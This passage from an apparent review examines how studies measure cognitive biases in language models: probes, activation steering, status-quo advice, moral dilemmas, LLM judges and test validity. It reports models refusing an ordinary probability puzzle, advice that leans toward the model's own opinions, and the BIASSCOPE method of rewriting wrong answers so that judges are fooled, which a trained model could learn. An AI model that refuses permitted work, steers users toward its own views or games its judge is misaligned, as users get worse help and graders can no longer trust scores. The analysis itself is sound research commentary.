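Huang and colleagues first used probes to distinguish prompts containing a bias trigger from prompts containing the same trigger and an instruction to ignore it. The probes were over 99% accurate, even in the earliest layers, where a model has done little more than encode the words. The researchers recognised that the probes had only detected the added instruction.

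The researchers then wrote guidance for both classes. For judgement tasks, they wrote in one version that earlier examples were reliable guides to the future and that such heuristics were efficient and reasonable. In the other, they wrote that earlier examples were not reliable and that heuristics could lead to systematic errors. The average accuracy was 97.8%, and the researchers concluded that the models represent the biases internally.

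But the two classes still contain different instructions. A probe can separate them by detecting whether the prompt recommends or discourages a shortcut, a difference that any model that understands its prompt has to represent. The probe was trained on labels that describe the prompt, not the answer, so it could reach the same 97.8% on a model that ignored the guidance and always answered correctly.

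Another of the paper's experiments shows that a probe can distinguish two conditions in the prompt but fail to do so during the answer. The researchers applied the probes to each token as the models wrote their answers. For option order, the probe had been 99.6% accurate on Llama's prompts, but during Llama's answers it separated the two conditions no better than chance (0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For social stereotypes, the separation during Llama's answers was perfect, but the probe might still have been detecting traces of the instruction. A more direct test would collect biased and unbiased answers to the same prompt and check whether a probe could predict which kind was coming.

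Probes trained on one model failed on the other, with an accuracy of 49.7%. The paper concludes that each model represents biases in its own way, but the result may only mean that nothing makes two separately trained networks store the same information in the same positions.

### Steering a model away from a bias

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal state as it runs. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations for each of the two kinds of guidance, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction v, and then removed some of that direction from the activations while the model answered:

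h′ = h − αv

where α is the strength of the intervention. They report that this cut the share of biased answers by 26–32%, with negligible side effects for Llama and larger ones for Qwen.

Those side effects come from a different experiment, which mostly used much weaker steering. The table compares the two experiments. The third column shows how much the share of biased answers fell at the weaker setting, and the last column shows the average change in accuracy on 25 other tests in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and general knowledge.

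| Model and type of bias | α for the 26–32% result | α for the side-effects test | Fall in biased answers at that setting (points) | Change on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama, comparing texts | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama, stereotypes | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama, option order | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
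| Qwen, comparing texts | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
| Qwen, stereotypes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen, option order | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

So Llama kept its abilities at a steering strength that reduced bias by only 5 to 9 points. Stronger steering may damage them. In a preliminary experiment, accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. Some of the 25 tests also can't show much damage because Llama scored close to zero on them even without steering. It scored 0.5% on Winogrande and 3% on PIQA, where guessing would give about 50%, so something was probably wrong with the prompts or the scoring.

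The paper also compares the learned directions with random ones, and the results undermine the claim that steering acts on the biases. At a strength of 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by an average of 0.120 across the eight combinations of model and bias type, and random directions of the same length lowered it by 0.113. The difference was not significant in any of the eight, and in three of them the random direction lowered the score more. Directions learned from one type of bias also worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that any large enough disturbance lowers the score, but argue that the learned directions' small average advantage shows they capture something about bias.

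Disturbing the model's internal activity could lower its bias score without improving any decision. The score is the share of answers that meet a definition of "biased", and a nonsensical answer may not meet it. A lower score doesn't show better decisions if the model can also no longer name the capital of France. A convincing result would need a learned direction that lowered the score clearly more than random ones did, at a strength where the model still answered ordinary questions correctly.

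### Which models the findings describe

A study's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its models. The newest models in *Instructed to Bias*, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023, and Sumita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The cross-tuning experiments used T5, OLMo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all small and old by the standards of late 2026. *CogBias* came out in April 2026 but tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which date from 2024. The newest models in any of these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are from late 2025.

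Replacing a model with a newer one can change a bias more than a remedy applied to the old one. GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority in 52.4% of pairs, and in 26.0% when given a warning, while GPT-4 did so in 21.4% without a warning. Intuitive errors fell even more when ChatGPT replaced GPT-3. However, newer models are not less biased on every test. Itzhak and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the older davinci-003 one example of the format. GPT-4 scored lower than davinci-003 for the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) but higher for the decoy effect with a more expensive target (0.38 against 0.00).

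The sizes of these effects are therefore of little use for predicting how the models of late 2026 behave. The finding that more reasoning did not reduce bias also applies only to the amounts of reasoning that the models produced, which averaged at most about 3,400 tokens on any question. It can't show what happens when a newer model reasons for much longer, or after training that specifically rewards good judgement. Steering directions don't transfer between models, so researchers have to extract them afresh from each one. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because they have no access to the activations.

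The variation between random seeds may be the most widely applicable result. If two training runs on the same data can produce opposite status-quo biases, a small update to a commercial model might also reverse its bias, though nobody has run the cross-tuning experiment on models of that size. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. A hospital or bank that tests a model for bias would need to repeat the test after each update, even if the new version scores the same on general knowledge.

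## Bias tests built on advice, medical and grading tasks

Some researchers now look for biases in how chatbots answer everyday requests, such as which car to buy, what to do about a friend, or which of two essays is better. These requests are closer to real use than choices between two gambles, which people seldom ask a chatbot to make, and the reply is usually a few paragraphs instead of an option letter. However, most of the requests have no correct answer, and their wording can contain hints that a sensible adviser would follow.

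### Keeping a policy and introducing one

In October 2026 Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo published a study of the advice chatbots give on climate-related decisions. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and sent each one to at least six of 11 models, a total of 54,888 prompts.

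The policy queries came in pairs. In one pair, a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers built 24 base scenarios by combining four topics, three user roles and two phrasings. They ran each scenario at every trade-off size from 1% to 100%, once as a new policy and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers, which another model sorted into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear". One researcher checked a sample by hand.

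The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. All 28,800 answers come from the 24 base scenarios, so the sample of situations is much smaller than the sample of answers.

The study's most quoted figure, 7.5, is easy to misread. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reports that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course than changing. But 7.5 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a "proceed" answer divided by the chance of any other answer. The overall percentages give a smaller ratio:

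(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) ≈ 4.5

The published figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario and chatbot, which usually gives a larger ratio than overall averages do. In raw percentages, the chatbots supported existing policies about twice as often as new ones.

This is less clearly a mistake. An existing policy has presumably survived some scrutiny, and people have adapted to it, so repealing it has drawbacks that never introducing it would not have. A human adviser might reasonably want a stronger argument for repealing the turbine pause than for declining to start one. The gap is still strikingly large, and the researchers have reason to worry about it because current policies and habits produce high emissions. Advice that favours them will tend to slow climate action, even if similar caution would be sensible on other subjects.

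The household topics gave weaker results. About 40% of the recipes the chatbots suggested were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were heat pumps. The researchers saw no strong sign of status-quo bias in the recipes or the heating recommendations. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car when the user's old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. Such a user may already have a charger at home, which is a good reason to buy another electric car.

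University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users from Norway, where such cars sell very well, than to users from Canada. In both countries, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. But market share is not a standard for good advice, because the best car for a particular user doesn't depend on what other people bought. Wynes suggests that users ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

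The policy result is the reverse of the one in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, where models on average avoided the option labelled as the status quo. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the benchmark, the status quo is only a label on one of two options, while in the Waterloo scenarios it is a working policy that somebody proposes to abolish. Being asked to make a decision may also suggest to a model that something needs to change, whereas a staffer who asks whether to repeal a policy may seem to want a reason to repeal it. Jhang's experiment supports the first explanation, because status-quo labels described as random barely moved models' judgements.

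Using the benchmark to predict the chatbots' policy advice would have given the wrong direction for the bias. This comparison covers only one bias, and the two studies used different sets of models. A proper check would give the same twenty or so models both kinds of test and compare the rankings. Agreement seems unlikely, given that two laboratory benchmarks ranked the same eight models quite differently on anchoring and framing.

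Open-ended advice can also reflect a model's opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first made models pick a side on a question, then compared the advice they gave to two users, one leaning towards that side and one leaning against it. In three of the printed examples, where the user has to act on the advice, the replies favoured the model's own side whichever way the user leaned, some openly and others not. The model that rated the replies did not receive the user's message, so a reply that only said "I agree with you" could not count as taking a side. But an opinion alone can't explain the Waterloo result, because a model that favoured the turbine pause would support it in both versions.

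### Moral advice and the word "no"

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule. The models either gave advice or answered as a research participant would. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists them as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

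On the first kind of dilemma, the models were more altruistic than the participants. On the second kind, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people did. A second, preregistered study, with 490 participants in the preprint, replicated this result. In that study, Cheung and colleagues also found that all the models except GPT-4o, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased.

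A tendency to say "no" can look like omission bias, a preference for inaction. Suppose a model endorses acting in 20% of cases when asked "Should I step in?" but in 60% when asked "Should I stay out of it?", because it often answers "no" to that too. A tester who used only the first wording would conclude that the model strongly prefers inaction. Using both wordings separates the two biases. The 40% average shows a much milder preference for inaction, and the 40-point gap is the effect of the wording. A preference for inaction may be defensible, since many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Advice that flips when the user rephrases the question is more clearly an error, because it violates invariance, which no moral theory defends doing.

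The same tendency may have contributed to the Waterloo result. In the turbine example, the chatbot rejected both the pause and its repeal, as a model that usually says "no" would. Also asking "Should we keep the pause?" would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for this tendency, unless the two phrasings of each scenario already controlled for it.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people on moral questions are unreliable.

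### A foul smell before the dilemma

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) based *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* on psychology experiments in which people seemed more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. In the main test, the model read a story, then the word "Later", and then a moral dilemma with two possible actions.

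The scenarios came from MoralChoice, an existing set of 1,367. In 687 of them, one action is clearly right, such as helping rather than ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run driver. The other 680 are dilemmas in which both actions break some moral rule. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three to four billion parameters each. They computed the probability of each action directly and averaged it over both orders of the options.

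In the ambiguous dilemmas, a story changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. These averages count increases and decreases alike. In the clear cases, unpleasant stories had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 3B, lowering its probability of choosing the right action by almost 30 points compared with no story.

Most of that drop came from the extra text rather than its unpleasantness. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered the figure by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so a neutral story about something like getting ready for work must have lowered Llama's figure by at least 20 points. Without the neutral stories, the whole 30-point drop would have looked like an effect of mood.

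A second test gives better evidence that the emotional content matters. The models judged 500 everyday situations involving other people as good, acceptable or wrong. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no story and by 53 compared with neutral stories. In a third test, which used 250 longer accounts of conflicts posted on Reddit, the direction of the effects varied between models. Of the material in the three tests, these posts are the closest to what people ask chatbots about. They already contain many irrelevant details, which may reduce the effect of adding an irrelevant story. The largest effects in the first two tests also came from small models that had to answer immediately, without a chance to reason that the story was irrelevant.

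### Diagnoses and summaries

Medicine should suit bias tests, because a case usually has a correct diagnosis and clinicians can provide a comparison. NEJM Clinician describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians each received six complex cases. The trial randomly assigned each physician to use either the usual reference tools alone or those tools plus GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not improve the physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group.

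The article also states that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro share human biases, but the trial can't show this because it measured only the quality of the diagnoses. A model can diagnose well on average and still be too easily swayed by, say, a colleague's opinion. To detect that, a tester could give both models and physicians each case twice, with and without a referral letter that suggests a wrong diagnosis, and measure bias as the loss of accuracy. Since a referral letter normally deserves some attention, a third version could state that the suggestion came from an unreliable source, much as Jhang varied the source of an anchor.

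The physicians in the trial who had GPT-4 evidently did not adopt enough of its better answers to improve their own, so they might also have ignored some of its biased ones. The harm a biased model does to a patient depends on how the physician uses its answers, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

Someone who reads only a model's summary is less likely to notice an error. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* reports that summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 27B, changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases. This resembles a framing effect in reverse, because the model does the framing and may sway the reader. The summaries can be checked against the original reviews, since a faithful summary of a lukewarm review should also be lukewarm. The overall rate does not show whether the summaries were mostly kinder or mostly harsher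 than the originals, so some changes may be noise.

### Models as judges

Much research on bias concerns models that grade other models' answers. According to Shaw and colleagues, an early study by Koo and colleagues (2024) identified at least six biases, including favouring answers based on their order, favouring longer answers and attending to irrelevant details. Models of that period could also follow a supposed majority, as GPT-3.5 did in about half of Sumita and colleagues' comparisons.

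A judge may be right to prefer longer answers, because they may be more complete. To check, a tester needs pairs in which one answer is known to be better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) considers the related idea of using real-world results to decide whether to keep a bias. Grading is one of the few realistic tasks where researchers can apply that standard. If one of two answers to a mathematics problem is wrong, a judge that prefers it has made a mistake, whatever the reason.

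In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to search for biases that nobody had listed in advance. They started with seven known biases. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrote the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. The rewrite was meant to leave the answer's conclusion unchanged. When the judge then preferred the worse answer, it had to explain its choice and expand on the explanation. The teacher proposed new biases based on these explanations, which included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word.

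To check each proposed bias, the researchers had the teacher rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They kept the bias if the judge then made more errors than on the original pairs. The results were:

| Judge | Errors, original pairs | Errors, rewritten pairs | Biases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.6% | 53.1% | 48 |
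| InternLM3 8B | 45.3% | 50.7% | 19 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 51.2% | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.4% | 48.1% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 52.5% | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 47.8% | 19 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 36.9% | 42.7% | 14 |

Random guessing would give 50%, so several of these judges were of little use even before the rewriting. Lai and colleagues checked that longer responses and changed answers did not explain the increases.

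The increases are probably too large, however, because the researchers used the same test set to select the biases and to measure their effect. If forty rewrites made no real difference, the error rate would still rise slightly by chance for about twenty of them. The method would keep those twenty as biases, and their average error rate would be higher than the original. Chance alone probably can't produce Llama's 10.8-point increase, but it could account for part of the smaller ones. Selecting biases this way also inflates their number. Measuring the selected biases on a fresh set of pairs would solve this problem.

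Errors rose most in mathematics, by 11.1 points on average. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that biases do more damage on simpler tasks. But each judge had also started with the fewest errors in mathematics, which left more room for its performance to get worse.

The researchers then used their method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, and tested five leading models on it. Four did no better than chance. This shows that a wrong answer can be rewritten to mislead strong judges. That matters if developers train a model to score well with a judge, because the model might learn the same tricks. The result doesn't show how often these judges are wrong about answers that haven't been rewritten to mislead them.

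### What the user said first

Most bias tests begin with the test question, but a real user may have revealed how they are thinking by then. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which found that even a neutral message raised most models' absolute bias scores, also tested whether a biased user makes a model biased.

The researchers combined nine biases in the user's message with nine in the model, using up to 300 of Malberg and colleagues' tests for each model bias. Another model wrote the messages, and a jury of three models checked that each one sounded natural and showed the intended bias.

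A message that showed the bias under test had no more effect than a message that showed a different bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first kind lowered the absolute score by 0.020 compared with a neutral message and the second by 0.026, a difference well within chance. The other seven models also showed no difference beyond chance. Biased messages overall produced lower scores than neutral ones in five models and higher scores in one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper suggests that training leads models to resist a bias that a user states openly, but the evidence for this is weak because steadier answers would also lower the absolute score.

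A user who states a wrong conclusion may influence a model much more than one who only reasons badly. In Xiao and Yu's test of search agents, a user's wrong suggestion sharply reduced some models' accuracy. The two studies used different models and measures, but a wrong suggestion, unlike biased phrasing, gives a model a specific claim to agree with.

### English, Hebrew and Russian

Nearly all the studies described so far used English. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on availability and confirmation bias problems in English, Hebrew and Russian. The study collected 1,521 answers from the models and 507 from people. It classified answers with Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's scheme, but based its definition of human-like on its own participants' answers instead of older publications.

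The models did better than people on a task that required applying a rule, but made errors similar to theirs on tasks that tend to prompt mental shortcuts. The results differed significantly between languages and between models. Grander and colleagues cite an earlier study that found differences between English, Italian and Spanish in ChatGPT-3.5.

Grander and colleagues suggest that a model's architecture interacts with the structure of a language in unpredictable ways, but there are simpler possible explanations. The models were probably trained on far more English text than Hebrew, including more discussions of these very problems, so they may recognise a problem in English but have to work it out in Hebrew. The translator's choice of words may also make the tempting answer more tempting. Testing several independent translations of each problem would show how much the results vary within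 a language.

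## Whether a test made for people measures the same thing in a model

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the property it was designed to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, uses a strict version of this idea, in which the property must exist in whatever takes the test and changes in the property must cause changes in the score. A clinical thermometer meets both conditions when used on a feverish child. In boiling water, it stays at the top of its scale, so its reading is repeatable but far too low.

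Repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of this and twelve other psychological tasks, leaving the digits in the prompt while the models answered. The models repeated nine-digit lists correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed three-digit lists correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A person who could remember nine digits that well would have little trouble reversing three. The models were presumably copying the digits from the prompt, and Hou and colleagues warn that the scores don't measure memory capacity.

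A score close to the human average can also mislead. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a model can get a normal-looking result on a personality questionnaire while ignoring its content. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item on extraversion, and half the items are reversed, so that a 4 counts as a 2. Its score is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is around the human average on such scales, even though it has agreed that it is both outgoing and reserved.

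Averages can mislead in bias tests too. In Lou and Sun's study, GPT-4 shifted its answers slightly towards factual anchors but nearly copied other people's predictions. Averaging these results gave an anchoring index of about 0.45, which looks fairly human.

### Reciting the answer or the error

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can make a model seem less or more biased than it is. On the Linda problem, for example, a model can answer correctly by repeating the published solution, or incorrectly by repeating the wrong answer that most students chose.

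In October 2025, Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tried to measure contamination in 21 models. They used four questionnaires, on personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The average results were:

| Task for the model | All 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number (similarity to the real text) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, for a generic description of the trait |
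| Fill in an item's missing key word | 39% | 79% | None for an uncontaminated model |
| Name the trait an item measures (score out of 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2, for guessing among five traits |
| State the points for each answer (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60, for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that gives a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73, for guessing on a five-point scale |

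Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models are contaminated, but the table supports this only for some of them. On average, the models' attempts to write out an item were no closer to the real text than a generic description of the trait. GPT-5 did clearly better, so it probably had memorised some items. The last three tasks don't require memorisation, because someone who had never seen the questionnaire could work out that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" is about extraversion, and that strong agreement should give a low score.

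The study is only indirectly relevant to bias tests, because personality and values questionnaires, unlike the Linda problem, have no correct answer or well-known mistake for a model to memorise.

A multiple-choice quiz can test more directly whether a model has memorised a question's wording. For *CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle questions in Russian and English, researchers took 580 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly in Russian but not in English. GPT-4o made three slightly reworded versions of each, and Gemini had to pick out the original. To detect any preference for certain positions in the list, the researchers also used a quiz that offered only reworded versions and "none of the above". They concluded that Gemini had probably seen the questions in training. The same method would suit the cab problem, but it could show only that a model had seen the text, not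 that the model relied on that text when answering.

### New versions of old problems

Binz and Schulz altered four vignettes by hand for GPT-3. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, did this on a larger scale, generating hundreds of new conjunction problems and syllogisms and making one kind of change at a time. They looked at the pairs in which a model got one version right and the other wrong. If the change has no effect, these pairs should split about evenly. With n₁₂ pairs in which only the original was right and n₂₁ in which only the changed version was right, the test is

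z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

A split of 60 to 30 gives z ≈ −3.2, which would rarely happen by chance.

In one experiment, researchers gave the models a solved example before each of 500 new conjunction problems. Every model did worse when the example was about "Bob" than when it was the original Linda problem. Both examples illustrated the same principle, so the name Linda probably acted as a cue. Most models also did worse on syllogisms when researchers replaced "all" and "some" with equivalent wording such as "a subset of".

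Another experiment suggests that the models also had a bias of their own. One problem describes Kai, a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. In the conjunction, Kai works in law enforcement and, depending on the version, takes part in cultural preservation groups or learns the ukulele. The models made more errors when the added detail was the preservation groups, which fit the description. Since the problems were new, the models can't have been repeating memorised answers.

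Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are not "genuine reasoners", but details that fit a description mislead people too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either. The experiment is better evidence of a human-like error than of an inability to reason.

Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, but Avena and colleagues found that models from 2026 were also less accurate on disguised paradoxes. Accuracy fell most in models that did not reason step by step. The researchers excluded one puzzle, based on the two-envelope paradox, because its new version required a different kind of effort from the original. This was sensible, because a fall in accuracy is evidence of memorisation only if the two versions are equally difficult.

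A model can recognise a problem and still fail to solve it. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, Llama 2 13b named the classic Monty Hall problem in nine of its ten answers, but at least five of those nine lacked sound reasoning. GPT-4 almost certainly had the Linda problem in its training data, yet answered it incorrectly in some runs. In Avena and colleagues' game with the valuable sheep, recognising Monty Hall led models to the wrong answer. A model's error on a famous problem therefore doesn't prove that the problem was missing from its training data.

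### Performance and competence

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish how well a system does on a task (*performance*) from its capacity to do well under ideal conditions (*competence*). A student can pass a test by cheating or fail it because of nerves, so performance doesn't always reflect competence. Researchers often suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that they are too quick to treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

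The main example comes from grammar. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English and tell it to reply with 1 or 2, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often shows a better grasp of grammar, because answering the question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about language.

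Answer formats can make a similar difference in probability problems. Avena and colleagues found that models did better when they were given a list of possible answers. They suggest that open questions require harder calculations and that seeing the right answer in a list can show a model how to reach it. Scores on open questions may therefore understate what the models know about probability, while scores on questions with listed answers may overstate it.

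Millière and Rathkopf also count limits on reasoning as an obstacle to performance rather than a lack of competence. This distinction makes sense for a math problem that a model can solve when it has room to write out the steps. The distinction is harder to apply to biases, because many human biases come from using a shortcut instead of working the problem out. People who break the conjunction rule often accept it once someone explains it. If a test had to remove every obstacle before an error counted as a bias, many human biases would no longer count either. Someone who relies on a model's answers needs to know whether the error occurs under the conditions in which they use it.

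A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a test in which a character makes a social blunder and the correct answer is that the character did not know some relevant fact. Llama 2 70B did better on it than both people and GPT-4. When researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model still tended to answer that the character did not. Conjunction problems have a similar weakness. The conjunction is usually the longer statement, so a model could avoid the fallacy by always choosing the shorter one. A tester could detect this by including pairs in which the longer statement is more probable, such as "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda has at some time had a job in an office, a shop or a bank".

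### Tests that are fair to both

Psychologists who compare animal species have long faced this problem. *Thinking Animals*, a review of a book on animal cognition, notes that the same task can be a different test for different species. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* sets out three conditions for a valid comparison: every animal must be able to perceive the task, have the physical skills to respond, and be motivated to take part.

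The nearest equivalent conditions for a language model are that it can process the question, can answer in the required format and does not refuse. Llama 2 70b refused to answer the Linda problem, citing harmful gender stereotypes, so its response is not evidence of how well it reasons about probability.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge the argument for species-fair tests, but reply that human tests may be the right ones for systems whose purpose is to produce human-like language. This is a good reason to use human tests to find out whether a model's answers resemble people's, but a weaker reason to assume that similar answers have similar causes. Producing human-like language is also not a model's only purpose, since developers train models to give correct answers in mathematics and programming.

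### Matching the conditions

The result of one comparison between people and models changed when a researcher matched the conditions more closely. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with "keys". People did better than language models on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

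A fairer test, with a few examples, can reveal a bias as well as a grammatical skill. Base Mistral showed a clear certainty effect only after Itzhak and colleagues had used examples to show it the answer format. Examples can also help too much, as Hagendorff and colleagues' solved doubling problems did, so they should demonstrate the task without giving away the solution.

Even with the same instructions, people and models may take different versions of a test. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people played a graphical game and the models played a text version. With extended reasoning, the models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but not at choosing what evidence to gather. The result for drawing conclusions might have differed if the models had needed to read the graphical display.

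### Who the human baseline describes

The human results used for comparison in bias tests often come from studies done in the 1970s and 1980s, with different participants and sometimes different wording. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and machines the same trials, and using enough people who have not seen the task before. Such people are hard to find for famous problems like the Linda problem, because people, like models, may have already read about them.

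In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) collected a new baseline by giving eleven classic tasks, with the same wording, to 914 people recruited online and to twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a set of answers came from a person or a model. Given one set from each, it would rank the person's as more likely to be human about 99.3% of the time. It worked almost as well with only the three most useful tasks as with all eleven.

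This is strong evidence that the answers differ, but not that either group is more biased. Dgani and colleagues used only one version of each task. For example, they mentioned the number 65 before asking about African countries in the United Nations, but did not test a lower number for comparison. Another task asked how many two-person committees can be formed from ten people. The answer is 45, and a model that reliably calculates it may be easy to distinguish from people who guess.

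Their procedure also shows how hard it is to test people and models under the same conditions. People answered all the questions in one session, while the twelve models received each question separately. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer one question directly in 90% of its first attempts, so the researchers kept asking until they had 200 direct answers. This suited their purpose, because refusals would have made the model too easy to detect. In a study of bias, repeating the question until the model answers would replace its usual response with an unusual one. The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have used a chatbot, which is not a problem for older baselines.

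Sampling one model many times does not produce a group comparable to a sample of people. If 40% of people commit the conjunction fallacy, some may commit it nearly every time and others never, whereas a 40% rate across one model's runs only shows how often a single subject makes the error. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites a failed attempt to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", the accuracy gained by averaging many people's guesses. The attempt failed because the simulated participants did not make independent errors. A study of one model can therefore describe that model's answers, but it can't treat the variation among them as differences between people.

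### Two proposals and one anchoring question

*From Prompts to Constructs*, which first appeared in 2025, proposes a *dual-validity framework* that draws on psychological testing to examine what a score means and on experimental design to examine whether a study can establish what caused a result. The framework requires more evidence for stronger claims. Saying that a model behaves in a certain way requires the least evidence, saying that it simulates people requires more, and using it to explain human thought requires the most.

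Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits, and to design new tests for AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) made a similar case about intelligence tests, partly because developers could study the human tasks and program solutions to them.

An anchoring question from Huang and colleagues' *CogBias* shows what each proposal would change. A model estimates how common a disease is after reading the question "Is it more or less than 80%?" The control version uses a low number instead of 80%.

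By the experimental part of the framework, if the two versions differ only in the number and the estimates differ reliably, the number caused the difference. But it may have done so by suggesting other facts. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports a study in which researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, and the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. Similarly, a question about 80% may suggest that the disease is common. Jhang's version of the test addresses this problem by attributing the number to a random-number generator.

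The measurement side asks whether the shift reflects a general tendency to anchor. Sühr and colleagues describe a simple model of test answers:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the property the test should measure, Xᵢ is the result on question i, αᵢ is a constant, λᵢ is how strongly that result depends on the property, and εᵢ is noise. *Measurement invariance* means that subjects with the same ξ have the same distribution of results, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores between groups may not reflect a difference in the property.

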